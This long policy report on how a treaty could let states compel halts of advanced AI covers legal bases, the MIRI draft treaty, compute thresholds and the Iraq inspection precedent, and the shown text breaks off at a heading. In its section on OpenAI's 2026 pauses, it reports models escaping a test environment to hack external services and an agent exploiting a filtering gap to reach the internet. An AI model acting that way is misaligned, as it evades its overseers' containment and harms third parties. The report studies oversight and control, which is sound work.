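# A Treaty Right to Interrupt Advanced AI and Its Enforcement Among States

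## What a right to interrupt AI would be

A right of interruption is a legal entitlement to have an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the computing site that runs it, halted until stated conditions hold. Within one country, a parliament can pass a law that lets a regulator order a company to turn a system off, and the police can enforce the order if the company refuses. Interruption is much harder between countries because the computers are in one state, the host state, while many of the people who fear what those computers are doing live in other states, whose governments have no authority to enforce a shutdown there. A treaty could supply that authority. Whether states could write such a treaty and enforce it depends on drafting decisions about what to stop, the legal basis for stopping it, who decides, who checks, who turns off the machines, and what happens when the host state refuses.

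Most supporters of such a treaty think AI may soon cause harm beyond the country that built it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, make the extreme version of this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks could escape human control and cause human extinction, whichever country it came from. Their text includes a full example treaty, the MIRI draft. They add that a halt would also help against misuse of AI, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability, so a government could want one without sharing their fear of extinction. The legal problem is much the same for all of these concerns.

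An interruption, strictly defined, is a compelled and temporary halt to an AI system. It has an end, at least on paper, because someone has set the conditions for restarting the system and someone is responsible for certifying that they have been met. A company that pauses its own project and can resume when it chooses has not undergone an interruption, because nobody compelled it to stop. Export controls, fines and reporting duties don't count either, because they put pressure on a developer while the machines keep running. Destroying a data centre doesn't count because it stops the data centre permanently.

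### What there is to stop

A modern AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Training sets the weights. A computer runs an enormous amount of text or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. No programmer writes the resulting behaviour line by line, which is partly why nobody can tell what the system will do by reading the file. Developers usually start with a long stage on general data (pre-training), followed by shorter rounds that fit the model to particular tasks (post-training). Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a job is called inference.

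Both training and inference run on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. The usual yardstick is a chip called the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, meaning one arithmetic step on a computer, and an H100 has a rated speed of 990 trillion of them per second. To get a feel for the scale, take DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need eight years for that at full rated speed. Ten thousand of them would need less than five days. (Real training falls well short of the rated speed, so both times are too short.)

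This arithmetic is why people who want to be able to stop AI development look first at chips. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised processors, which need a building, a great deal of electricity and an identifiable owner. A finished model is much less tied to a place, because its weights can be copied like any other file and inference can continue in another building or country after the first site shuts down. An order to halt a released model at one site may therefore achieve very little, whereas an order to halt a training run leaves the model unfinished. Scher and colleagues conclude that the time to stop is before a dangerous model exists, since controlling inference afterwards would take more invasive measures. A treaty's drafters would have to decide separately how many FLOP should bring a training run within its reach.

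### Three ways to write the right

A treaty can let outsiders stop an AI system through any of three legal forms. These place very different obligations on the host state, and people who have different forms in mind can easily misunderstand each other.

The most conventional form of the right is a duty to stop. The host state promises to shut the system down when a designated body orders it to, and ignoring the order breaches the treaty. The host's own regulators or police, rather than foreign personnel, carry out the shutdown under domestic law, so the host needs a statute giving them that power. Two clauses of the MIRI draft work this way, according to MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide to the text. Under Article IV, each party agrees not to conduct training above set limits or permit it within its jurisdiction. Under Article VII, a monitored facility must shut down if inspectors cannot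 verify what its chips are doing.

A remote power to interrupt AI would let someone outside the host state shut down its chips. For example, chips could be designed to stop working unless a foreign government or an international agency sends them a new digital permit every few weeks. The host state would have to agree only once, when it lets the mechanism in, and after that nobody would need its cooperation as long as it didn't tamper. But the mechanism has to be developed first, and it has to withstand the owner's attempts to disable it. Scher and colleagues want their coalition to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, but they describe remote techniques for checking chips as being at an early stage, and they point out that an owner whose chips nobody can find could decline to update the software on them. Their draft therefore begins with inspectors who have physical access.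 A remote power is also politically difficult, because whoever holds it could abuse it to switch off a country's data centres.

In its most drastic form, the right allows other states to stop the system themselves on the host's territory, by sabotage, seizure or attack. Article XII of the MIRI draft authorises narrow cyber or military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence, in an emergency or after the alternatives have run out. Breaking into a data centre's network from abroad also belongs in this category, because the host never agreed to install a switch. If the host joined the treaty, however, it agreed that other states may take such action against it. Whether a state can give that sort of consent in advance is a question about the legal basis of the whole scheme.

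The forms can be compared by how often the host state must cooperate. Under a duty to stop, it must cooperate when it signs and again when the order arrives, at which point its government may badly want to refuse. A remote power requires the host to agree at the start and not interfere afterwards. A permission to act requires only the host's signature, but it shifts the burden and the danger of a clash onto whoever carries out the stop.

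Real clauses can blur these distinctions. In the MIRI draft, the international agency may pause a training run if its monitoring finds something alarming. The pause rests on a duty to stop if the host's engineers turn off the machines because the treaty obliges them to, but on a remote power if the agency can turn them off from its own console. "Pause" could mean either, so a drafter should specify which.

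### What international law allows without a treaty

Without a special treaty, international law gives a state almost no means of interrupting an AI system that runs in another state. Each state has exclusive public authority over its territory, including any data centres there. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that no state may exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule permits it, so a foreign regulator cannot send officers into a data centre. A government can order companies under its own jurisdiction to turn off machines they own abroad, but it has no such option when the operator is outside its jurisdiction.

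The principle of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another over matters that the other is free to decide. The International Court of Justice made coercion central to this rule in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Whether to allow a training run is such a matter unless the host state has agreed to give up that freedom. Pressure short of coercion is lawful, though it is hard to tell where coercion begins. In the same judgment, the Court did not treat the American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of this principle.

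Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. An air strike on a data centre falls under the ban, so the attacker would have to justify it as self-defence or get Security Council authorisation. A remote shutdown that breaks nothing is harder to classify. Governments disagree about whether it would violate sovereignty. The British Attorney General argued in 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty applies to cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention, and the French armed forces ministry took the opposite view in 2019. A state that wants to use a remote switch without a legal dispute each time should first get the host's agreement in writing.

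States can create a right to interrupt AI by consent, under the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Article 26 binds parties to a treaty in force and requires them to perform it in good faith. A host state that has accepted a duty to stop therefore cannot cite sovereignty to refuse an order to stop, since accepting the duty was itself a use of its sovereignty. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party without its consent. For obligations, Article 35 requires that consent to be express and in writing.

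The Article 34 rule is a serious limit for AI, because a dangerous system could appear in a country that never signed. Article I of the MIRI draft is meant to address this by denying non-parties the AI chips, and the factories for making them, that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. The parties could lawfully promise one another not to sell such chips, but that promise would not give them a right to turn off the ones a non-party already has.

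### What a state may cut off at its own border

A worried government can already cut telecommunication links under an existing treaty. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that coordinates telephone, radio and data links between countries. The Constitution of the ITU (1992), in force since July 1994, recognises in its preamble each state's sovereign right to regulate its telecommunication, and two later articles apply this right to stoppages.

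The first paragraph of Article 34 of the ITU Constitution lets a state stop a private telegram that appears dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, to public order or to decency. The state must tell the office of origin unless doing so would itself be dangerous. The second paragraph lets a state cut off "any other private telecommunications" on the same grounds. Article 35 is broader because it covers the service as well as individual messages. A member state may suspend the international service altogether, or only for certain routes or kinds of traffic, whether outgoing, incoming or in transit. It needs no particular ground, but it must immediately notify every other member through the ITU's Secretary-General. Under Article 36, states accept no responsibility towards users, so the treaty doesn't help a customer who loses money because of an interruption.

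This power is useful against some threats. If users at home are buying access to a model hosted abroad, or if automated attacks are arriving from foreign servers, the government can block the traffic, and so can a third country that carries it. But both articles let a state act only on its own networks. A training run can continue for months inside one building without any international connection, and users in the host state can still reach a released model even if neighbouring states block it. Blocking traffic also does not recover weights that somebody has already copied.

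The ITU Constitution does not give states a way to interrupt AI in other countries either. Jamming a foreign data centre's satellite link would conflict with Article 45, which requires all radio stations to operate without harmful interference to the services of other member states. In Articles 34 and 35, member states "reserve" a right, meaning that each keeps a power it already had as a sovereign, whereas a right to interrupt AI would require them to hand over a power.

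### Whether any AI treaty goes further

The obvious treaty to check for a right to interrupt AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states separate from the European Union, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI (Council of Europe, 2024).

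The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence gives no party the power to halt a system in another party's territory. The closest provision is Article 16(4), which requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government makes that judgement for itself, and any ban applies within its own territory. Each party also sets up its own oversight bodies under Article 26. The conference of the parties can make recommendations, and Article 29 leaves the parties to settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

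Under Article 3, the convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training an unreleased model is research and development of this kind, so the convention exempts much of the activity that a right to interrupt would be meant to cover. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to further limit the convention's effectiveness.

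The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month wait. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21, by the count of the Council of Europe (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, shows no other ratification. Because the EU is not a member state, its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The signatories include the United States but not China. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, borrows the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's phrase "expressive hard law" for a treaty like this, which is binding in form but whose institutions have not started work.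 Until it enters into force, signatories have only the general duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

Other agreements that cover AI come no closer to a right to interrupt it. A friendship treaty between Britain and Germany, in effect since 8 October 2026, provides for cooperation on AI, defence and space, but Report's *Британия и ФРГ ратифицировали договор о сотрудничестве в обороне и ИИ* (2026) mentions no power to halt anything. EU law goes furthest. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines for refusal. This gives a supranational body real power, even over foreign companies, but only over access to the EU market. A company willing to give up European customers can keep its computers running.

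No treaty in force appears to let one state halt an AI system in another. This conclusion is not based on a survey of every bilateral technology agreement, but a power this intrusive would probably have been noticed. Portfolio also reports that no unified international system of AI oversight exists.

### The MIRI draft

The right has been written down only in proposals, and the fullest text available is the MIRI draft, which Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. The first three of its fifteen articles set out the purpose, definitions and institutions. Articles IV to VII limit training and require monitoring of chips, chip factories and large computing sites, and Articles VIII and IX restrict some research. The rest cover information and inspections, disputes, action against violators, the testing of new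 models, amendment and withdrawal. The draft is mainly a ban on building superintelligence, and stopping machines is only one part of it. A government could want a right to interrupt AI without wanting the ban.

The draft initially gives control of the scheme to the United States and China, though other states may join. Two bodies run it. The Executive Council, whose first members are those two countries, sets policy and the budget and approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits that one party requests at a site in another). It acts only by consensus, so either country can block any proposal. The Coalition Technical Body tracks chips day to day, checks what they are used for, oversees research controls and collects information. Its Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council can recall that person at any time. In an urgent case the Director-General may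 tighten certain technical limits alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that the political will to adopt their draft does not exist. They judge that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. The sentence about political will remained when Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the proposal under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026. This report uses the draft as its running example because it has articles, numbers and procedures that a critic can test, regardless of its chances of adoption. Scher and colleagues call many of those numbers guesses that need further study. They cite arms-control treaties in support of nearly every article,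 as evidence that states can agree to similar clauses, but they warn against treating those treaties as proof that the clauses would work for AI.

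## Deciding what must be stopped

An order to halt an AI system has to name something that people can stop, such as one training run, a service that customers use, a whole data centre, the chips, or the research behind new models. An order that names only "the AI system" is too vague, because a company could comply by closing its website while it kept running the same model in its laboratories.

### Five things an order could name

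A training run is the easiest of these to stop. An engineer sends a command that ends the job, and the chips are idle within minutes. Developers of large models regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so a halted run loses only the progress since the last save. Finished models and all other work in the building can continue. The developer bears nearly all the loss, in idle chips and delay. But a checkpoint from late in the run is already a working model, possibly a dangerous one, and somebody could copy it to another site and resume training there. An order to stop a run should therefore also forbid using or moving its checkpoints.

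To halt a deployed service, the operator stops passing customers' requests to the model. This is just as quick, but it cuts off customers, including firms that have built the model into their own products. The company keeps the weights, and its staff can go on using them unless the order forbids that too. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, halted some of its own work twice in 2026 after its models misbehaved. Both times the trouble began in its research systems, so taking ChatGPT offline would not have prevented either incident.

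Shutting down a whole data centre stops every run and service in it, so nobody has to work out which job is the dangerous one. Cutting the power takes seconds, though an operator would want some hours to close jobs in order. Everybody else who rents machines there, perhaps a bank or a hospital, loses them too, so the harm spreads through the host state's economy. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded ways of halting AI by how ready the technology was. Controls at the level of the data centre, such as kill switches for the chips, got the top grade, for methods with no technological hurdle left. Controls built into the chips got the bottom grade, for methods without a working prototype. The three call these grades, which date from July 2025, preliminary.

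An order against chips could mean removing or disabling existing chips, or making no more of them. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on production, which they consider feasible because a few dozen advanced factories make the chips and rival governments could easily check that those factories were idle. Chips already sold would keep working, so a moratorium would not stop a run in progress. Instead, it would prevent growth in computing capacity over several years. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that the world's AI computing capacity would otherwise grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. A moratorium would hurt chipmakers and all buyers, including those with harmless plans.

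A government halts research by banning certain kinds of work, not by shutting down machines. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and they would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Existing models would keep running, and research on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue, but researchers doing the banned work would lose their field. A ban like this needs legislation and takes a long time to have any effect, so it is useless in an emergency. The MIRI draft includes one anyway, because better methods would gradually make its limits on computation ineffective.

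### What OpenAI halted in 2026

OpenAI's two pauses are the best evidence so far of what a stop at a leading developer covers. Both were voluntary, so neither was an interruption in the strict sense, and nearly everything known about their scope comes from OpenAI.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first halted inference by its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then cleared the other workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest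 models intended for release. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold, and Fortune reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. Even so, OpenAI said the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the inference being monitored.

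The September pause was wider and shorter. On 20 September, an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) was doing a search exercise in training without access to the live internet. It found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, at least where a critical security boundary was at stake. A stop that is meant to take minutes can therefore take hours, even when the developer wants it, has its own staff running the system and needs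 to end only one job.

OpenAI abandoned that model's training for good, then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the wider halt to 25 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October, after what OpenAI counts as 11 days. That count starts with the incident on 20 September, so the wider halt lasted about six days if it began on 25 September. The restart covered internal inference, which suggests the public service had kept running. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) confirms the restart date and adds that OpenAI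 had barred internet access for training.

Neither pause fits neatly under "run", "service" or "data centre". OpenAI defined its pause by what a model could reach, namely code, tools and the internet. A treaty could do the same, which would let a lot of harmless computing continue, but it would have to define "tool use" far more precisely than a company's statement does. It would also need an exception for safety tests. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and The Tribune reports that they found previously unknown flaws through which they reached the live internet. A ban on all tool use would have prevented these tests, which showed OpenAI what to repair.

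### The numbers in the MIRI draft

A treaty also needs a rule for when its limits apply, and the MIRI draft mainly uses the number of FLOP in a training run. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ must be approved and monitored by the coalition, and runs above 10²⁴ are banned. Post-training is capped at 10²³ FLOP, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty.

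Inspectors can't see FLOP from outside a building, so the draft has a second limit, on chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s has to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose a size that individuals very rarely own and that would make a forbidden run on unmonitored chips too slow to be worthwhile. How slow takes only a few steps to work out:

1. At 990 trillion operations per second each, their rated speed on 16-bit numbers, sixteen H100s manage 1.584 × 10¹⁶.
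2. On 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, the chips work twice as fast: 3.168 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.
3. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they do useful work half the time, the speed falls back to 1.584 × 10¹⁶.
4. Dividing 10²² by that speed gives about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

The other limits follow by multiplying by 10 and by 100.

| Limit in the draft | What happens above it | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
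|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years |

Using 8-bit numbers speeds up the work but doesn't help a developer hide it, because the draft counts every operation in the format used if that gives the higher total.

The chip limit protects the top threshold fairly well but the lower ones badly. Somebody with 16 H100s in an undeclared room could pass the monitoring threshold in just over a week, or retrain an existing model beyond the post-training limit over a summer, without owning a cluster that the treaty covers. Both would breach the treaty, but no inspector would be there to notice. The owner could also spread a run over several small clusters. Ten of them, working together with no loss of efficiency, would reach 10²⁴ in 73 days. This is also illegal, because the draft treats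 machines networked to share a workload as a single cluster, but someone would have to discover that they were connected.

### How a fixed number ages

Computation has a major advantage as a criterion: a developer can calculate it before a training run begins, using the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration, without judging how capable the model will be. Barnett and colleagues therefore gave computation thresholds their top grade for readiness and capability thresholds their middle grade.

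But a given number of FLOP trains a better model every year, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. Later estimates vary widely. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. They attributed much of the rest to methods that help only at large scale.

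The choice of estimate matters greatly to a treaty. After five years, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve roughly what took 8 × 10²⁴ at the start if training efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year, 2.4 × 10²⁶ if it improves threefold, and 10²⁷ if it improves fourfold. At the lowest rate, the draft's ceiling would last for years with an occasional adjustment. At the threefold rate, after about 15 months a legal run would match DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the permitted computation. Runs at the draft's ceiling are small by frontier standards, which is some reason to expect the slower rate, but it would be rash to base a treaty on that expectation.

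Lowering the limits as methods improve would soon become impractical. If methods improve threefold a year, a cluster limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after two years. By the third year, a single H100 would exceed it. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous on this path, and they doubt that monitoring them would be feasible or desirable, which is why they propose a ban on research. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years' progress.

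Training FLOP also don't measure what a model gains after training. Some newer models give better answers when they compute for longer on each question, but the draft's thresholds don't count this computation because it is inference. The draft could therefore leave a modest training run unrestricted even if the resulting model becomes dangerous when run with a lot of compute.

### Stopping on a test result or an incident

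A treaty could instead forbid models with certain capabilities. OpenAI's internal rules, for example, rate a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. A capability limit like this is much closer to what governments fear than any count of operations, and it doesn't go out of date when training becomes cheaper.

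OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026 because of what the model might be able to do. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. The episode also shows how difficult testing is. The company said on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, but did not conclude that it was until 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on one benchmark that measures the ability to exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI was testing its own model willingly, whereas a host state that wanted its model to pass could choose easier tests or give the model poor instructions.

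A more basic objection is that a model has to exist before anyone can test it. Scher and colleagues point out that the field has no reliable way to predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and they conclude that limits should be set conservatively in advance. Testing at every checkpoint would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Reaching a capability threshold also need not lead to a long stop. OpenAI decided that its safeguards were sufficient and went ahead with Astra's release, with tighter access to its cyber abilities. A treaty would have to specify whether a failed test leads to a halt or only to extra precautions.

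An incident is harder to dispute than a theory about future capabilities. If a model has broken into somebody's servers, the victim has evidence. Even an incident that does little harm can justify a broad halt. The September agent did very little harm, but according to OpenAI's statement in Business Standard, the company's safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Once that assumption failed for one run, it was doubtful for the others, which is a good reason to pause all of them.

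Incidents are still a poor main criterion, because they trigger a halt only after harm has occurred. For the risks that most worry Scher and colleagues, it might then be too late to act. A developer that expects a halt after every reported incident also has a motive to stop reporting them, and many incidents leave traces only in the developer's own records.

Each criterion works best for a different kind of restriction. A FLOP limit suits a standing rule on training because it applies before a run starts. An incident is a better trigger for an emergency halt to a whole class of activity, such as all tool use by a given model. Capability tests are most useful just before a developer releases a model or its weights. Drafters shouldn't leave these tests to the developer's goodwill. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities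 outran its ability to control them.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and no order can bring the copies back. The developer can delete the original and take down the download page, but people who already have the file can keep running it, pass it on or train it further. A stolen model poses the same problem, except that the authorities may not know who has it. Barnett and colleagues warn that this kind of spread "could make control of models impossible".

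Running an advanced model often takes only a small amount of hardware. In 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120B, which it designed to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, the amount an H100 has. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Someone could therefore run several copies of a model like this without coming near that limit, even though training gpt-oss-120B took about five times the computation the draft would allow.

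Shutting large sites would still limit how many copies can run at once and slow heavy retraining. But to stop every copy, a government would have to control ordinary computers, and Barnett and colleagues give monitoring of consumer hardware their lowest grade for readiness. They give the same grade to models that run only on particular chips and to models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses. Restrictions on open release get the top grade, and security for the weights gets the middle one.

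A right of interruption therefore has to take effect before the weights leave the developer's control. An order against a training run or a service should stop the machines and also prohibit publishing the weights, selling them, or transferring them to another site while the halt lasts. If a model is already public, a treaty can at most limit its large-scale use.

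## Choosing the legal basis

When a halt must take effect before a model's weights leave the facility, there is no time to argue about whether the order is binding. Drafters can choose among three legal bases: the host state's consent in the treaty, powers that the parties give to an international organisation, and a decision of the UN Security Council under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind states and authorise sanctions or force. Any of these can support a duty to stop, but they differ in whether anyone other than the host state may carry out the halt and whether they apply to states that never signed the treaty.

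### Consent in the treaty

Consent is the simplest legal basis, and it is enough for a duty to stop. A host state that accepts this duty in a treaty is bound until the treaty ends or the state lawfully withdraws, even if it changes its mind. By contrast, a government that lets foreign troops in as a favour may ask them to leave whenever it likes.

Consent can also cover a power to stop machines remotely. In its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, treats an act as lawful towards a state that validly consented to it, provided the act stays within the limits of that consent. If a host state agrees that an agency may withhold permits from chips running unapproved training, the agency would exceed that consent by cutting off the whole data centre to pressure the government in a trade dispute. The clause should therefore specify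 which machines the agency may stop, on what grounds and for how long.

The consent must also be genuine. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it was procured by an unlawful threat or use of force, such as a great power's threat to bomb a small country's data centres. A treaty that reluctant states join in order to keep buying chips would probably be valid, because the conference that wrote the Convention condemned economic coercion in a separate declaration but did not make it a ground of invalidity.

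### Powers given to an organisation

An international organisation has the powers its members give it, along with those it needs to do its job. Giving it the right to order a stop is still a form of consent, but the host consents to a procedure without knowing the result. The host may later lose a vote and have to obey.

The Council of the International Seabed Authority already has a similar power over deep-seabed mining. Under Article 162 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it can issue emergency orders suspending mining operations to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. These orders apply to seabed outside every country's territory, so no government has to accept a stop on its own soil, as it would if the order applied to a data centre on land.

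Proposals for AI organisations often give them weaker powers. China formally proposed one in July 2025, and a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that it should be a treaty-based body that harmonises safety standards and monitors compliance. An organisation that may only monitor cannot order anyone to stop. The technical body in the MIRI draft can pause training, but the United States and China hold vetoes, so each keeps control of a stop on its own territory. The other parties would have to obey decisions they can't block, and drafters should expect them to object.

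Delegation can support a duty to stop or a remote power. It is a poor basis for force, because states can't give an organisation a right to use force that they don't have themselves. Article 53 of the UN Charter also bars regional organisations from taking enforcement action without Security Council authorisation.

A binding decision doesn't guarantee obedience either. Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, recalls that a tribunal in The Hague struck down China's expansive claims in the South China Sea a decade ago, under the same law of the sea convention. China's foreign ministry called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper". Browne expects Beijing to see an arms-control agreement on powerful AI models as containment too. The MIRI draft partly answers that worry by giving China a veto, but the veto also means the organisation can't order China to do anything China opposes.

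### An order from the Security Council

Chapter VII is the only one of the three bases that applies to a state outside the AI treaty. All 193 UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council needs no further consent from the host. It must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as interrupting telecommunications, or authorise force under Article 42. The Council could therefore use any of the three legal forms, by ordering a host to shut down a site, requiring it to accept a remote switch, or letting other states stop the machines themselves.

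The Council has read "threat to the peace" broadly. It found one in Somalia's humanitarian disaster in 1992 and another in the West African Ebola epidemic in 2014. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it required every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. The Council could also treat a training run that seemed likely to produce a very dangerous model as a threat to the peace, if enough members wanted to.

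Iraq after the Gulf War is a good test of how much such an order can achieve against an unwilling government. Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which could inspect any site, whether or not Iraq had declared it, and took possession of banned items or supervised their destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear part. A trade embargo remained in place to make Iraq comply.

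By its own count, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agent and 48 long-range missiles. In 1996 it oversaw the demolition of Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory.

Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991, soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to intercept lorries carrying equipment for enriching uranium. That September, Iraqi forces held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team refused to give up documents it had found. Until July 1995, Iraq denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme. It had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, so it could not prove that they were gone. A government that deleted a model's weights would similarly be unable to prove that no copy remained.

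In October 1998, Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM altogether. It backed down in November under threat of air strikes, but on 15 December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that it was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left the next day, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. They argued that Iraq's breach had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation of force. Russia and China rejected this argument, and the Council had not held a new vote to authorise the attack. UNSCOM never returned, and its successor did not begin inspections in Iraq until November 2002.

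Few targets of a Council order will be as weak as Iraq was in 1991. It had just lost a war, it was under an embargo, and no permanent member was protecting it. Even so, inspectors needed its cooperation every day and had not finished after seven years. After the invasion of 2003, American-led investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Disarmament had largely worked, but nobody had been able to confirm it. The American government had also weakened Iraq's reasons to cooperate in 1997, when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. The host of a halted AI system would be just as reluctant to cooperate if it didn't believe that compliance would lead to a restart.

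### The veto

A Security Council order needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. The United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, could therefore each veto an order against their own data centres.

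Permanent members use the veto to protect their partners as well as themselves. In 1971, when India intervened in East Pakistan, its partner the Soviet Union vetoed resolutions calling for an immediate halt to the fighting. In 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the judgment against it in the *Nicaragua* case. Koplow (2016), in *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament*, sees the veto as an obstacle to enforcing a future nuclear disarmament treaty, and an AI treaty would face the same obstacle.

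The five permanent members of the Security Council could promise in the AI treaty not to veto its enforcement. Breaking this promise would violate the treaty, but the veto would still defeat the resolution, because the voting rule is in the UN Charter and Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties. Chapter VII of the Charter is therefore a realistic basis only against a state that none of the five wants to protect. Agreement between the United States and China would be enough to run the treaty in the MIRI draft, but not to enforce a treaty under Chapter VII, because Russia, Britain and France also have vetoes.

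### Agreeing in advance to be stopped by force

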